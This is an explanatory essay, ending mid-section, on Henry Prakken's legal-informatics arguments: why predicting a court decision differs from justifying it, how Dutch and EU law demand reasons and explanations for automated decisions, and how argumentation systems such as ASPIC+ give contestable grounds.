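# Henry Prakken on legally accountable and contestable AI decisions

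## What the law asks of an automated decision

Henry Prakken is a Dutch lawyer, philosopher and computer scientist who studies how computers can reason about law. According to *Henry Prakken*, his profile for a Stanford law conference, he took master's degrees in law (1985) and philosophy (1988) at the University of Groningen, and in 1993 earned a doctorate at the Free University Amsterdam with the thesis *Logical Tools for Modelling Legal Argument*. He held a chair in legal informatics and legal argumentation at Groningen while working in computer science at Utrecht, where he later became professor of AI and law, as Utrecht University's *Henry Prakken appointed as Professor of AI & Law* reports. Prakken's own page, *Artificial Intelligence and law*, lists him as president of the field's international association in 2008–2009. In 2018 he published an article on "robot judges" in the *Nederlands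 Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal. That December, Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, cited it twice in a letter to the Senate, published by the Eerste Kamer as *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018). Dekker first cites Prakken as one side of a dispute over whether computers could ever judge cases, and later to support treating people and machines as a team.

In *Is the Robot Judge Near?* (2020), his English translation of the article, Prakken argues that people who expect automated courts have confused predicting a decision with making one. He told Utrecht University that a bare prediction "is of no use to a judge". A judge must give grounds drawn from the law and the facts of the case, so a program that cannot supply them cannot do the judge's job, however often its predictions are correct.

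Prakken writes that a computer can decide alone when it can establish the facts automatically and nobody needs to interpret them legally, as with speeding. Many other cases, including ones lawyers find routine, fail one of these conditions. He held this view partly because the language software of 2018 could not reliably turn a citizen's own story into legal categories. That software has since improved greatly, but the demand for grounds does not depend on how good it is.

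### A refused benefit

Whether Prakken is right depends on what the law requires of a decision, and the usual terms for these requirements are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman applies to her municipality for income support. The municipality uses software to score her application for fraud risk, and then refuses it.

A *justification* of the refusal consists of the legal grounds that support it, whatever process produced it. For example, the statute might exclude anyone with savings above a certain sum, and she has more. An *explanation* is an account of how or why a system reached its output. The software might have scored her file high because she had moved house three times in two years and her income went up and down. That account can be accurate and still contain no legal ground, since no statute makes moving house a reason to refuse support. If the municipality can offer nothing else,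 it has not justified the refusal.

Suppose instead that the refusal letter cites the savings limit and a figure above it. If the figure is right, the municipality has justified its decision. But the figure came from another agency's database, the letter does not name that agency, and the official who handles her objection checks the figure against the same database. She lacks *contestability*, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and its grounds. Such cases occur in Dutch administration. Dekker's letter, following the legal scholar Corien Prins, describes "chain decisions", in which one authority builds on data from another, so a citizen who wins an objection against one decision may find the other unchanged.

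*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable decision-maker to answer for a decision and bear the consequences. The municipality must defend the refusal in court and pay what it owes if it loses. It cannot send her to the company that sold it the software.

Prakken writes mostly about justification and explanation. Contestability and accountability come from the wider debate, and we have to infer what his work implies for them.

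The Dutch childcare benefits scandal closely resembled the example. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) recount in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that the tax authorities used an opaque model to build risk profiles for benefit fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded money back from families under suspicion. A risk profile may be a reason to open a file, but it cannot be the legal ground for reclaiming the money.

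Human judges show why the law distinguishes explanation from justification. As Dekker observed in the Eerste Kamer letter, nobody can observe a judge's thinking or closed deliberations, so the law requires judges to state convincing reasons. Opacity alone therefore does not disqualify a machine, or it would disqualify judges too. The problem arises when nobody can give adequate grounds for the machine's output.

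### Rules and patterns

How easily someone can do that depends on how the software works. A *knowledge-based system* applies explicitly written rules, cases or arguments to the facts. The simplest kind stores legislation as if-then rules, such as "if savings exceed the limit, then no entitlement". Prakken notes that such systems have proved useful in social security, tax and immigration because civil servants made many mistakes with long and logically complex regulations, which computers handle well.

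A *data-driven system* learns statistical patterns from examples, without anyone writing the rule. Developers give it thousands of old files with their outcomes, and it adjusts until it can reproduce those outcomes fairly well and predict outcomes for new files. Systems that score fraud risk or predict court rulings are usually of this type.

The same text can both explain and justify a knowledge-based system's decision. The rule the program applied and the fact that triggered it show how it reached the decision, and they also justify the decision if the rule states the law correctly. An explanation of a data-driven system's decision normally doesn't justify it, because it lists the features that affected the score, and someone still has to find the law that supports the decision.

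The advantage has limits. A rule-based program cannot argue for one reading of an ambiguous statute over another, because its builders chose the reading when they entered the rules. It also cannot give reasons for setting a rule aside in an exceptional case. Argumentation systems, the more ambitious designs that Prakken has worked on for most of his career, are meant to overcome these two limits. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, add that even a simple rule-driven system is hard to interpret once its decision tree grows large enough.

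### The duty to give reasons

Article 121 of the Dutch Constitution requires judgments to contain the grounds on which they rest, and the procedural codes repeat the requirement. Under the General Administrative Law Act, a public authority's decision must rest on sound reasoning (Article 3:46), and the authority must state that reasoning when it announces the decision (Article 3:47). These duties apply whatever technology is used, so a municipality that refuses an application owes the applicant reasons whether the recommendation to refuse came from an official, a rulebook or a neural network.

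Dekker wrote in the Eerste Kamer letter that a court cannot justify a judgment by calling it the inevitable result of a statistical analysis of earlier case law, because that does not explain why the analysis should dictate the result in the case at hand. He added that the need for reasons grows as algorithms become more complex and less transparent. Prakken makes a very similar argument, although Dekker did not cite him at that point. A minister's letter does not bind a court, but the premise of this one is the text of the Constitution.

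Judges had already extended the demand to calculations. On 17 May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, set requirements for how far people must be able to inspect the data and calculations behind an authority's decision. The dispute involved software that calculates how much nitrogen lands on protected nature areas. The ruling bears on contestability more than on justification, because people who oppose a decision need to be able to check its calculations even when its legal ground is sound.

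Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, covers disputes over civil rights and obligations as well as criminal charges. It therefore applies mainly to the court that reviews the refusal, and less to the municipality's first decision. It requires judges to give reasons and proceedings to be adversarial, which means that the parties must get to see the relevant material the court has. A risk score in the case file would presumably count as relevant material. It is less clear whether the parties could also demand to know how the software produced the score, and Metikoš and van Domselaar report that no case law yet settles what Article 6 means for AI in the courtroom.

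### The right to an explanation

Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that litigants need an explanation of an automated system's output even when the judge must give reasons. A person who does not know how a system profiled them, or why it generated a particular legal argument, cannot say whether it relied on correct and reasonable grounds. The judge's reasons may be formally flawless and still rest on a machine's mistake that nobody in the courtroom could see. Metikoš and van Domselaar quote the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who call contestation without explanation a "meaningless endeavor".

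How much explanation a litigant should get depends on what one thinks contestation is for. On a law-and-economics approach, it serves only to catch errors at an acceptable cost, so a court could skip explanations in minor traffic cases whenever they cost more than the errors they would prevent. Ronald Dworkin held that people have a moral right to a correct decision whatever the cost to society, which rules out skipping explanations on those grounds. Others value the chance to respond even when it doesn't change the result, because it treats the litigant with respect. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards a relational theory, mainly because it focuses on whether people can use the right to contest in practice.

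The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, contains the older of two such rights. Article 22 restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if the person explicitly consents, they are necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision; in the third, the authorising law must provide safeguards. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Directive 2016/680 has a separate rule on automated decisions in policing and criminal justice.

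Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have given these provisions more force. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), from December 2023, a lender refused someone a loan after a German credit agency supplied a poor score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check. The Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works, and said the main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, and a complex formula is not enough. If it claims trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on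 both sides.

The word "solely" still greatly narrows the GDPR right. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that the right would cover only true robot judges, while the systems courts use assist a human. OLGA sorts and searches cases in Germany, ADELE is a pilot that can predict outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, and a Dutch pilot uses a language model to help write criminal verdicts. Their conclusion is somewhat too pessimistic in light of *SCHUFA*, because a human signature does not take a decision outside the rule if the decision in practice follows the score. The rule probably still does not cover a judge who actually weighs the output against other material, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether a judge did so.

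Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was meant to fill this gap. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called for it during the negotiations, and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must let people challenge decisions effectively. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the article's text. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems, and does not require them to be based "solely" on that output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the organisation using the system a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's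 role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This last phrase is closer to requiring a justification than the GDPR's "logic involved", though the article does not expressly require legal grounds.

Neither law specifies what kind of explanation is sufficient. ADELE's users get a general description of how the system works but no explanation of why it made a particular prediction, which is of little help to someone disputing their own case. Case-specific explanations of complex models can be unfaithful to the model, because the usual techniques probe it from outside and approximate its behaviour. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a litigant given an unfaithful explanation may spend the hearing attacking a factor that hardly affected the output.

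### The AI Act in December 2026

The Act's high-risk category includes many of the uses of AI that concern Prakken, who appeals to it in his later work on testing. Annex III lists systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, several law enforcement tools, and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The municipality's fraud score could well fall into the last group. The main requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, include risk management, training data quality, usable instructions and human oversight.

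Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. The legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were running late. The timetable below is based on the regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

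| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling | In application since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | In application since 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties for chatbots and generated content | In application since 2 August 2026; older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
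| High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including justice, law enforcement and benefits | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, as the law firm Goodwin stresses in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Under these duties, a person may learn that they are dealing with a machine, but not why a decision went against them.

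It is harder to say when Article 86 begins to apply. The Omnibus neither amends it nor lists it among the postponed provisions, so on paper it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right exists only where a system is high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1, as the contents list beside the European Commission's *Article 86* shows. The Omnibus postponed that section too for Annex III systems. The more natural reading is that no Annex III system counts as high-risk in law before 2 December 2027, so the right cannot apply to those systems until then. A claimant could reply that the Annex III list is already public. The regulation's text does not resolve the point.

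Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date only if the design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On a literal reading, a benefits office that installs its software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design might not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation until that deadline.

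An applicant refused in December 2026 therefore does best to start with the older law. The General Administrative Law Act entitles her to the reasons for the refusal, and she can challenge them in court. If the decision was automated, or followed a score closely enough, the GDPR also entitles her to learn how the score was produced.

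## Why a prediction is not a legal reason

Prakken has argued in several articles that an accurate prediction of what judges would decide is not itself a good reason to decide that way. Someone who accepts that judges must give reasons could still think it is. He wrote most of these articles with Floris Bex, an AI researcher at the universities of Utrecht and Tilburg. The articles are about *outcome predictors*, algorithms that predict what a court will decide, which Prakken also calls decision or judgment predictors.

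### The Strasbourg predictor

The outcome predictor he discusses most concerns the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which rules on complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 cases about three articles of the Convention, which cover torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. They removed the part of each judgment that announces the outcome and, for each article, counted how often the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases occurred in the remaining text. They also grouped phrases that occur in similar cases into 30 "topics". A learning algorithm gave each word, phrase and topic a weight for or against a violation. They trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the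 remaining tenth, and did this ten times with a different tenth each time.

The best version got 79% of the cases right on average. It combined the topics with the judgment's "Circumstances" section, which contains the applicant's story. Predictions from the section with the legal arguments were the least accurate, at 62%, partly because many of the judgments have no such section.

Prakken says that the algorithm counts words, in response to a *Daily Telegraph* report that it could weigh legal evidence and even moral considerations. The only justification it could give for a prediction is that certain words appeared a certain number of times in the judgment so far, and that judgments with those words usually end in a finding of a violation.

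Prakken also denies that the algorithm predicts anything, because it needs a large part of the judgment whose outcome it is supposed to predict. The Court writes that text after it has decided the case. Aletras and colleagues used published judgments because they could not get the applications and briefs, and they acknowledge that the Court may have worded the facts to suit the outcome. But they say that the Court mostly takes its facts from national courts and that the parties rarely dispute them. Prakken overstates his point when he writes that the algorithm needs much of the Court's own legal argument, because it was about 76% accurate with the "Circumstances" section alone.

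This practice is still common. In *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, a keynote at the AI and law conference JURIX, Prakken (2024) cited a survey by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict judgments. In 159 of them, the algorithm needed the decision itself. In the other 12, its accuracy was below 80%.

Some algorithms do predict decisions before a case starts. One correctly predicted 70% of the US Supreme Court's decisions from information such as the type of dispute and the lower court it came from. But none of that information concerns the merits of the case, so it cannot be a legal ground for the decision either.

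### Would it be better to always guess "violation"?

Prakken called the algorithm's 79% score disappointing. According to the Court's database, 84% of cases of this kind end in a violation, so always guessing "violation" would do better than the algorithm. *The legal prediction industry* (Bex and Prakken, 2020) made the same comparison with a later Strasbourg predictor, which scored 75%, while always guessing "violation" would supposedly score 76%.

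These comparisons are unfair to the algorithms. Aletras and colleagues selected equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so a constant guess scores 50% on their test. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a paper on judgment prediction, lists the later predictor's data as balanced too. The algorithms therefore beat the constant guess by 29 and 25 percentage points.

Prakken's figure does point to a real problem, though. Suppose the 2016 predictor, with its 79% accuracy, recognises both outcomes equally well and is given 100 cases in the real proportions, 84 violations and 16 non-violations. It would get about 66 of the violations and 13 of the non-violations right, a total of 79, which is five fewer than always guessing "violation". It would still be more useful in one way, since a constant guess never identifies a non-violation, as Bex and Prakken admit in a footnote. But it would also label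 about 18 violations as "no violation", so more than half of its "no violation" predictions would be wrong. Its developers could adjust it to the real proportions, but until they do, a judge can't tell from the 79% how far to trust a particular prediction.

The later predictor had a more serious weakness. When its developers trained it only on cases older than the ones it had to predict, its accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, depending on how recent the training cases were. This is the test that matters in practice, because a judge would want predictions about new cases. The developers also reached 65% accuracy using only the judges' surnames.

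Later studies did not steadily improve on these scores. *The Judge Variable* reports that neural networks trained on 11,000 Strasbourg cases reached up to 82% in 2019, but that more recent studies scored lower, even with 20,000 cases and more advanced models. Today's language models are far more capable than any of these systems, so low scores are a poor basis for rejecting prediction. Prakken's main argument would also apply to a predictor with a high score.

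### From a score to a single case

Judges decide on legal grounds. Suppose a criminal judge thinks it matters whether the accused would lose his job if he went to prison. Unemployment is related to where people live, so an algorithm trained on past sentences will find that a person's address helps to predict who goes to prison. Its predictions may be quite good, but, as Bex and Prakken point out, a judge could not acceptably tell a man that he is going to prison because he lives in the Bronx, while his accomplice gets a conditional sentence because he lives on the Upper East Side. The phrases that most strongly predicted a violation in the later Strasbourg predictor, "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", are no better as legal grounds.

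A defender of prediction could accept all this and still argue that a judge could use the prediction to find out what most of her colleagues would decide, without having to cite it in her judgment. If nearly all of them would decide one way, that is presumably the right way.

Bex and Prakken (2021) address this version in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*. They ask whether a prediction gives the judge a "decision probability", the probability that an arbitrary competent and rational judge assigned to the case would take the predicted decision. They write this as Pr(*X* | "*X*"), where *X* is the decision and "*X*" is the algorithm's prediction of it.

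If 85% of the algorithm's predictions of "violation" were correct in a test, then Pr(*X* | "*X*") was 85% for the old cases in that test. Getting from this frequency to a probability for the case before the judge takes two steps.

The first step is to assume that the frequency will hold for future cases. It will if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the algorithm predicted its test cases correctly for the right reasons rather than through accidents in the data. The drop to 58–68% suggests that at least one of these conditions often fails.

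The second step goes from future cases in general to this one. Bex and Prakken think it fails even if the first succeeds, because applying a frequency to a single case assumes that nothing else we know about the case is relevant. That assumption is reasonable for a ball drawn from a well-mixed urn, but the 2024 keynote gives an example where it isn't. If 98% of Italians eat pasta every week and Claudia is Italian, we might put the probability that she does at 98%, until we learn that she is allergic to pasta. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Claudia belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we should use the class that fits everything we know about her. A judge always knows more about a case than what an algorithm predicted, so the frequency for all cases with that prediction does not apply to the one being decided.

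Suppose a predictor is always right in clear cases and usually wrong in hard ones.

| Type of case | Cases | Correct predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Hard | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 100 | 85 | 85% |

A judge who trusts the 85% figure in a hard case is misled, because predictions in such cases are wrong three times out of four. The prediction doesn't show which type of case she has, so she has to study the case to find out. Bex and Prakken conclude that she can then just as well ignore the prediction.

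The argument proves that a judge can't treat 85% as the probability for her case, but it doesn't prove Prakken's claim in the keynote that predictions give judges no useful information at all. In this example the predictor is never wrong in clear cases, so if a judge thinks her case is clear and the algorithm disagrees, either the case is harder than she thought or she has made a mistake, and both are worth knowing. Prakken and Bex's claim that only the content of an explanation can indicate whether the predicted decision is a good one is better supported. For this reason they make an exception for predictors that work from legally relevant factors and can state those factors as grounds. Even then, they want the judge to look at the grounds and ignore the score.

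Better statistics are unlikely to solve the problem. Developers could test the algorithm separately on narrower types of case, but collections of legal cases are usually small, and the groups soon become too small to give reliable figures. Choosing legally meaningful groups also amounts to modelling the law by hand. The algorithm could instead report a probability for each case, but Bex and Prakken reply that this number need not be related to whether the prediction is correct, since an algorithm can assign a high probability to a wrong decision. Developers can check for this by testing whether predictions given a probability of 70% come true about 70% of the time. But the result is again a frequency for a group of cases, and the judge still knows things about her case that the algorithm never received.

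These objections don't rule out using predictors for purposes other than deciding cases. A company that litigates often can save money with an algorithm that estimates its chances of winning slightly better than its own staff do, whatever the estimate is based on. Researchers can also use predictors to look for bias in past decisions.

### Consistency, cancer and the long run

People who want judges to use predictors usually appeal to consistency. They are right that equality before the law requires courts to treat like cases alike, and that a person's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is available. Babic, Chen, Evgeniou and Fayard suggest in the *Harvard Business Review* that an AI system can learn from someone's past behaviour what they would decide "absent lapses in rationality". A judge could then use it to check her own decisions for such lapses.

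Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, reply that whether an algorithm makes judicial decisions more consistent depends on what consistency means. If it means that different judges would decide the same case in the same way, a court could guarantee it by ordering them all to follow one algorithm. The algorithm's accuracy would rise to 100% because everyone obeyed it, and any mistakes in the old decisions would tend to become law. If consistency means that similar cases get similar outcomes, a bare prediction is little help, because the judge cannot see which cases the algorithm treated as similar. An algorithm that works from text may also miss a small difference in wording that is legally very important.

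These replies are convincing against blind obedience, but less so against the modest use Babic and colleagues have in mind, where the judge remains free to disagree with the algorithm. Whether this use would make judges more consistent is an empirical question, and Bex and Prakken rightly say that we can't assume judges are less consistent without the algorithm.

Another argument compares judges with doctors. One source is Jamie Susskind's *Future Politics* (2018). The argument is that if an algorithm recognises skin cancer better than oncologists do, an oncologist has to consult it, and perhaps the same should apply to judges. Bex and Prakken answer that the doctor and the cancer algorithm do the same task, and that a microscope can show which of them was right. An outcome predictor is more like an algorithm that predicts what the doctor will say. If the doctor misses a tumour, as the algorithm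 predicted, the prediction counts as a success. In their words, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." A predictor with a perfect score would therefore reproduce judges' mistakes as well.

Giovanni Sartor privately raised the hardest objection with them. He asked whether it would be rational for judges to always follow the algorithm if research showed that they made fewer mistakes that way than by studying the details of each case.

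Bex and Prakken say that the case for relying on predictors depends on whether legal procedure should minimise errors over many cases or do justice in the individual case, which is "a matter of legal policy". If the aim is fewer errors, they concede that they have no objection in principle to relying on predictors that demonstrably reduce them. They believe that most procedures now aim at individual justice, and that changing this would require major changes in legal thinking. They compare the choice to bank lending. The bank wants to limit its total losses, so it can sensibly rely on statistics about groups of customers, while each customer wants the bank to look at her own circumstances.

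The comparison helps them less than it seems to. The bank's interest in its total losses conflicts with the customer's interest in a loan, but a litigant with a good case and a court that wants fewer errors both want the correct decision. If following the algorithm led to fewer wrong decisions, litigants would on average be better off in that respect, though some would be worse off, such as those with hard cases in the example above. A litigant's better complaint would be that nobody gave her legal grounds, a complaint that rests on the duty to give reasons rather than on probability. It would also be hard to show that errors had fallen, because researchers would first have to establish which decisions were legally wrong, and lawyers have no independent test for that.

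Prakken also worries about how predictions would affect judges who are officially free to ignore them. In his keynote, he quotes a Dutch judge who said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they deviated from an algorithm's prediction, and would "have a problem" if they deviated too often. This view treats the predicted decision as the normal one, which the reference-class argument shows to be a mistake. Bex and Prakken fear that judges would feel unjustified pressure to accept predictions and would think less hard about their cases.

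The evidence so far does not support this, though it concerns a different kind of tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal justice, most of it American. They found that the scores had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and judges often overrode them. Judges might behave differently in a court that counted their deviations.

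### Algorithmic experts

Risk scores come from algorithms that estimate a fact relevant to a decision, such as the risk of reoffending or nitrogen emissions. Bex and Prakken call these *algorithmic experts* and have no fundamental objection to them. An algorithmic expert does the same task as a human expert, and events can prove either of them wrong, since a person who leaves prison either reoffends or doesn't. Bex and Prakken would let a judge use an algorithmic expert only if she has sufficient insight into its quality, and they want admissibility rules like those for human experts.

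Their own reference-class argument complicates this distinction, because it also applies to risk scores. A judge may know things about an accused person that the algorithm does not take into account, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples), so she cannot simply treat a risk score as that person's probability of reoffending either. The difference between the two kinds of algorithm must therefore lie in the question each is used to answer. A probability can be a proper reason for a finding of fact, but not for a conclusion of law.

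Admissibility rules would matter because prediction tools are imperfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of how well six American pretrial tools distinguish people who go on to reoffend or miss their hearing from those who don't. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparisons with human predictions gave mixed results and are difficult to make, partly because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

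Bex and Prakken add that judges are not experts in these fields, so critically examining the grounds of an algorithmic expert's prediction "makes less sense". They would rather have technical experts determine whether the algorithm is good enough in general. One of their own examples, the nitrogen software AERIUS, is a good test of this view. In its May 2017 ruling on farm permits, *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Council of State (Raad van State) explains that the authorities used AERIUS to work out whether an activity needed a permit and could get one.

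The Council of State decided that it was not enough for AERIUS to be freely available online with 190 fact sheets. The central passage, quoted by Benhadi (2019) in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the system fully, in time and on their own initiative. People had to be able to assess these, or have them assessed, and dispute them with reasons. Otherwise the system would be a "black box" to anyone opposing a permit, and the court could not review whether the permit was lawful.

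The court found specific gaps. Nobody could see how the government had arrived at the percentages of farms it expected to close. The fact sheets did not describe how AERIUS allowed for farmers moving animals to farms near the Peel nature areas. The calculations behind the exemption for the smallest amounts of nitrogen were missing. The government had used a scenario of 2.5% economic growth, partly as a buffer against uncertainty, but the court could not tell how much growth it actually assumed or how large the buffer was.

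The growth scenario is a policy choice, and engineers could approve the software in general without asking whether that choice was justified. Bex and Prakken are right that a judge can't redo the calculations, but she doesn't have to, because someone who opposes a permit can hire an ecologist to find the weak assumption. The judge can then hear both sides, as she would with human experts. This works only if the authority discloses what went into the calculation. In a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen, the minister argued that the objectors' expert could have made an appointment to look at the data in a noise model. The Council of State held that the minister should have supplied the data unasked, or at least stated in the noise report where people could inspect them.

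The admissibility rules that Bex and Prakken want could include such a duty of disclosure. Its main purpose would be to help the parties, who may find the grounds of a calculation useful even when the judge does not.

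## How a machine can give reasons that people can dispute

Prakken's alternative to prediction is a program that applies legal knowledge to the facts and gives the grounds for its result. Governments have long used the simplest kind, the rule-based system, because officials made so many mistakes with complex regulations. Prakken (2024) reports in his Utrecht inaugural lecture, *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, that Dutch research from the 1980s and 1990s found legal defects in more than half of the decisions on social assistance applications.

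### When a program can decide alone

In 2017 Frits Bakker, then president of the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, suggested automating routine court cases. Prakken replied with his two conditions for full automation. The program must be able to establish the facts automatically, for example from a government database, and the facts must not need legal interpretation.

Complaints about online fraud show why the second condition is hard to meet. Suppose someone reports a fraudulent web shop in her own words, and the legal question is whether the seller used "cunning tricks". She lacks the expertise to answer it, and her lawyer can't answer it for the court without doing part of the judge's work. A current language model can at least propose an answer, so meeting the condition now depends less on technology than on who has the authority to decide what a vague legal term means.

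The designers of one Dutch benefits system decided what a legal term meant without being given the authority to do so. The law made a late application inadmissible unless the applicant had a reasonable excuse. According to a 2018 Tilburg thesis by Van Eck, which Prakken cites, the designers programmed "reasonable excuse" as "at most 7 days late". The system would therefore excuse someone who forgot and applied six days late, but not someone who applied nine days late after emergency surgery. Prakken objects that this choice ultimately belongs to the judge, who will often look at the circumstances. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, describe the general problem as a transfer of interpretive power from the official who handles the case to the engineer who builds the system. The engineer could instead have the program ask the official whether there was an excuse, though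 this would make the process less automated.

The program can fully explain a refusal under the 7-day rule by stating that the application was nine days late and the limit is seven. But the law contains no such limit, so this explanation does not justify the refusal.

Van Eck also found, in two case studies, that officials' systems had trouble with unusual cases, and that it was hard to explain both how the systems worked in general and how they reached individual decisions. This counts against Prakken's claim that knowledge-based systems are transparent because we know exactly which knowledge they contain and how they apply it. Prakken attributes the trouble with unusual cases to a political choice to put standardisation and legal certainty above justice in the individual case. The poor explainability surprised him, and he suspects that the systems were badly designed, but says this needs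 more research.

He may well be right, since a program that applies explicit rules can keep a record of every rule it used. But this only makes transparency possible. Whether an applicant benefits depends on whether the builders kept that record and put it in a form she can read.

### How arguments attack each other

An argumentation system can hold conflicting rules and readings of the law at the same time, which a simple rule-based system cannot. It builds the arguments on each side and determines which ones withstand the counterarguments. Prakken's best-known framework for this is ASPIC+, which he set out in 2010 and developed further with Sanjay Modgil.

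An argument in ASPIC+ starts from premises and applies rules to reach a conclusion. Some rules are strict and have no exceptions. Most legal rules are *defeasible*, which means that they support their conclusion unless there is a good enough reason against it. An opponent can attack an argument in three places:

- *Undermining* attacks a premise.
- *Rebutting* attacks a conclusion that follows from a defeasible rule.
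- *Undercutting* attacks the step between them, by showing that the rule does not apply here.

Suppose a woman applies for income support ten days late because her child was in hospital.

| Argument | What it attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Municipality: the application was late, and late applications are inadmissible | | Rejected |
| Applicant: her child was in hospital, which is a reasonable excuse, so the rule on late applications does not apply | Undercuts the municipality's use of that rule | Accepted |
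| Municipality: she could have applied online, so she had no reasonable excuse | Rebuts the conclusion that she had one | Rejected |
| Applicant: the server log shows that the website was down | Undermines the premise that she could have applied online | Accepted |

Priorities determine whether an attack on a premise or a conclusion succeeds. The attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target. Here the log is better evidence than the municipality's bare assertion, so the attack succeeds. An undercutting attack succeeds whatever the priorities, because an exception stops the rule from applying.

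The program then accepts every argument that faces no successful attack, here the one about the log. It rejects every argument that an accepted argument defeats, including the claim about applying online. Next it accepts arguments whose attackers have all been rejected, and it repeats these steps until nothing changes. It therefore accepts the excuse and rejects the municipality's original argument. Without the log, the two claims about the excuse would attack each other, and if neither had priority the program would accept neither. An official would then have to decide, knowing exactly which point was unresolved.

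The parties can also argue about which arguments take priority. Janeček and Sartor use the rule "No vehicles in the park", a standard example in legal philosophy. A park guard stops a child, Tom, on his bicycle because a bicycle is a vehicle in ordinary language. Tom's side replies that the rule is meant to let families enjoy the park safely, so it doesn't apply to children's bicycles. If arguments from purpose outrank arguments from ordinary language, Tom may ride in. Someone who disagrees with that ranking can attack it with another argument.

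All of this depends on people supplying the rules and the reasons for ranking them. Prakken concedes that this has proved difficult on a large scale for matters such as weighing interests or a sense of fairness. Most successful systems therefore cover a small area of law.

### The police tool for web-shop fraud

The Dutch National Police use one of these. Floris Bex and his team built an online tool for people who are thinking of reporting fraud by a web shop or in an online auction. The police receive tens of thousands of such complaints a year, and the tool checks, among other things, whether a complaint is serious enough to investigate. It runs on ASPIC+. Some of its rules come from legislation and case law, and police experts supplied others to interpret the legal terms.

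The complainant types in what happened, and fairly simple language software extracts the facts. The tool then uses them to build arguments for and against possible fraud. For example, it counts a product's failure to arrive as a sign of fraud, but a well-known quality mark for the shop as a sign against it. The tool works out which side wins and advises the complainant whether filing a complaint makes sense.

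Prakken considers this a success for the combination he proposed in 2018, in which language software processes the input and an argumentation system reasons about it. He says the task was manageable because the tool need not decide whether the story is true, since the police investigate that once someone files. This protects an accused shop better than it protects a victim. If the tool wrongly advises against filing and the victim follows the advice, nobody investigates. The tool is good evidence that argumentation systems can work outside the laboratory, but it gives advice at the start of a procedure, which is a much smaller role than deciding whether someone receives a benefit.

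### Arguing from a past decision

Often the law provides no rule to put into a program, only *factors*, which are legally relevant features of a case that favour one side. For example, European data protection law lists considerations, such as how sensitive the data are, for deciding whether an organisation may reuse personal data for a new purpose, but it does not specify how to weigh them. In such situations, lawyers compare the case with earlier ones.

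Prakken uses a theory of precedent from the philosopher John Horty. In this theory, a past decision for one side settles a new case if the new case has at least the same factors for that side and no additional factors against it. Every difference between the cases then makes the new one stronger for that side. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*.

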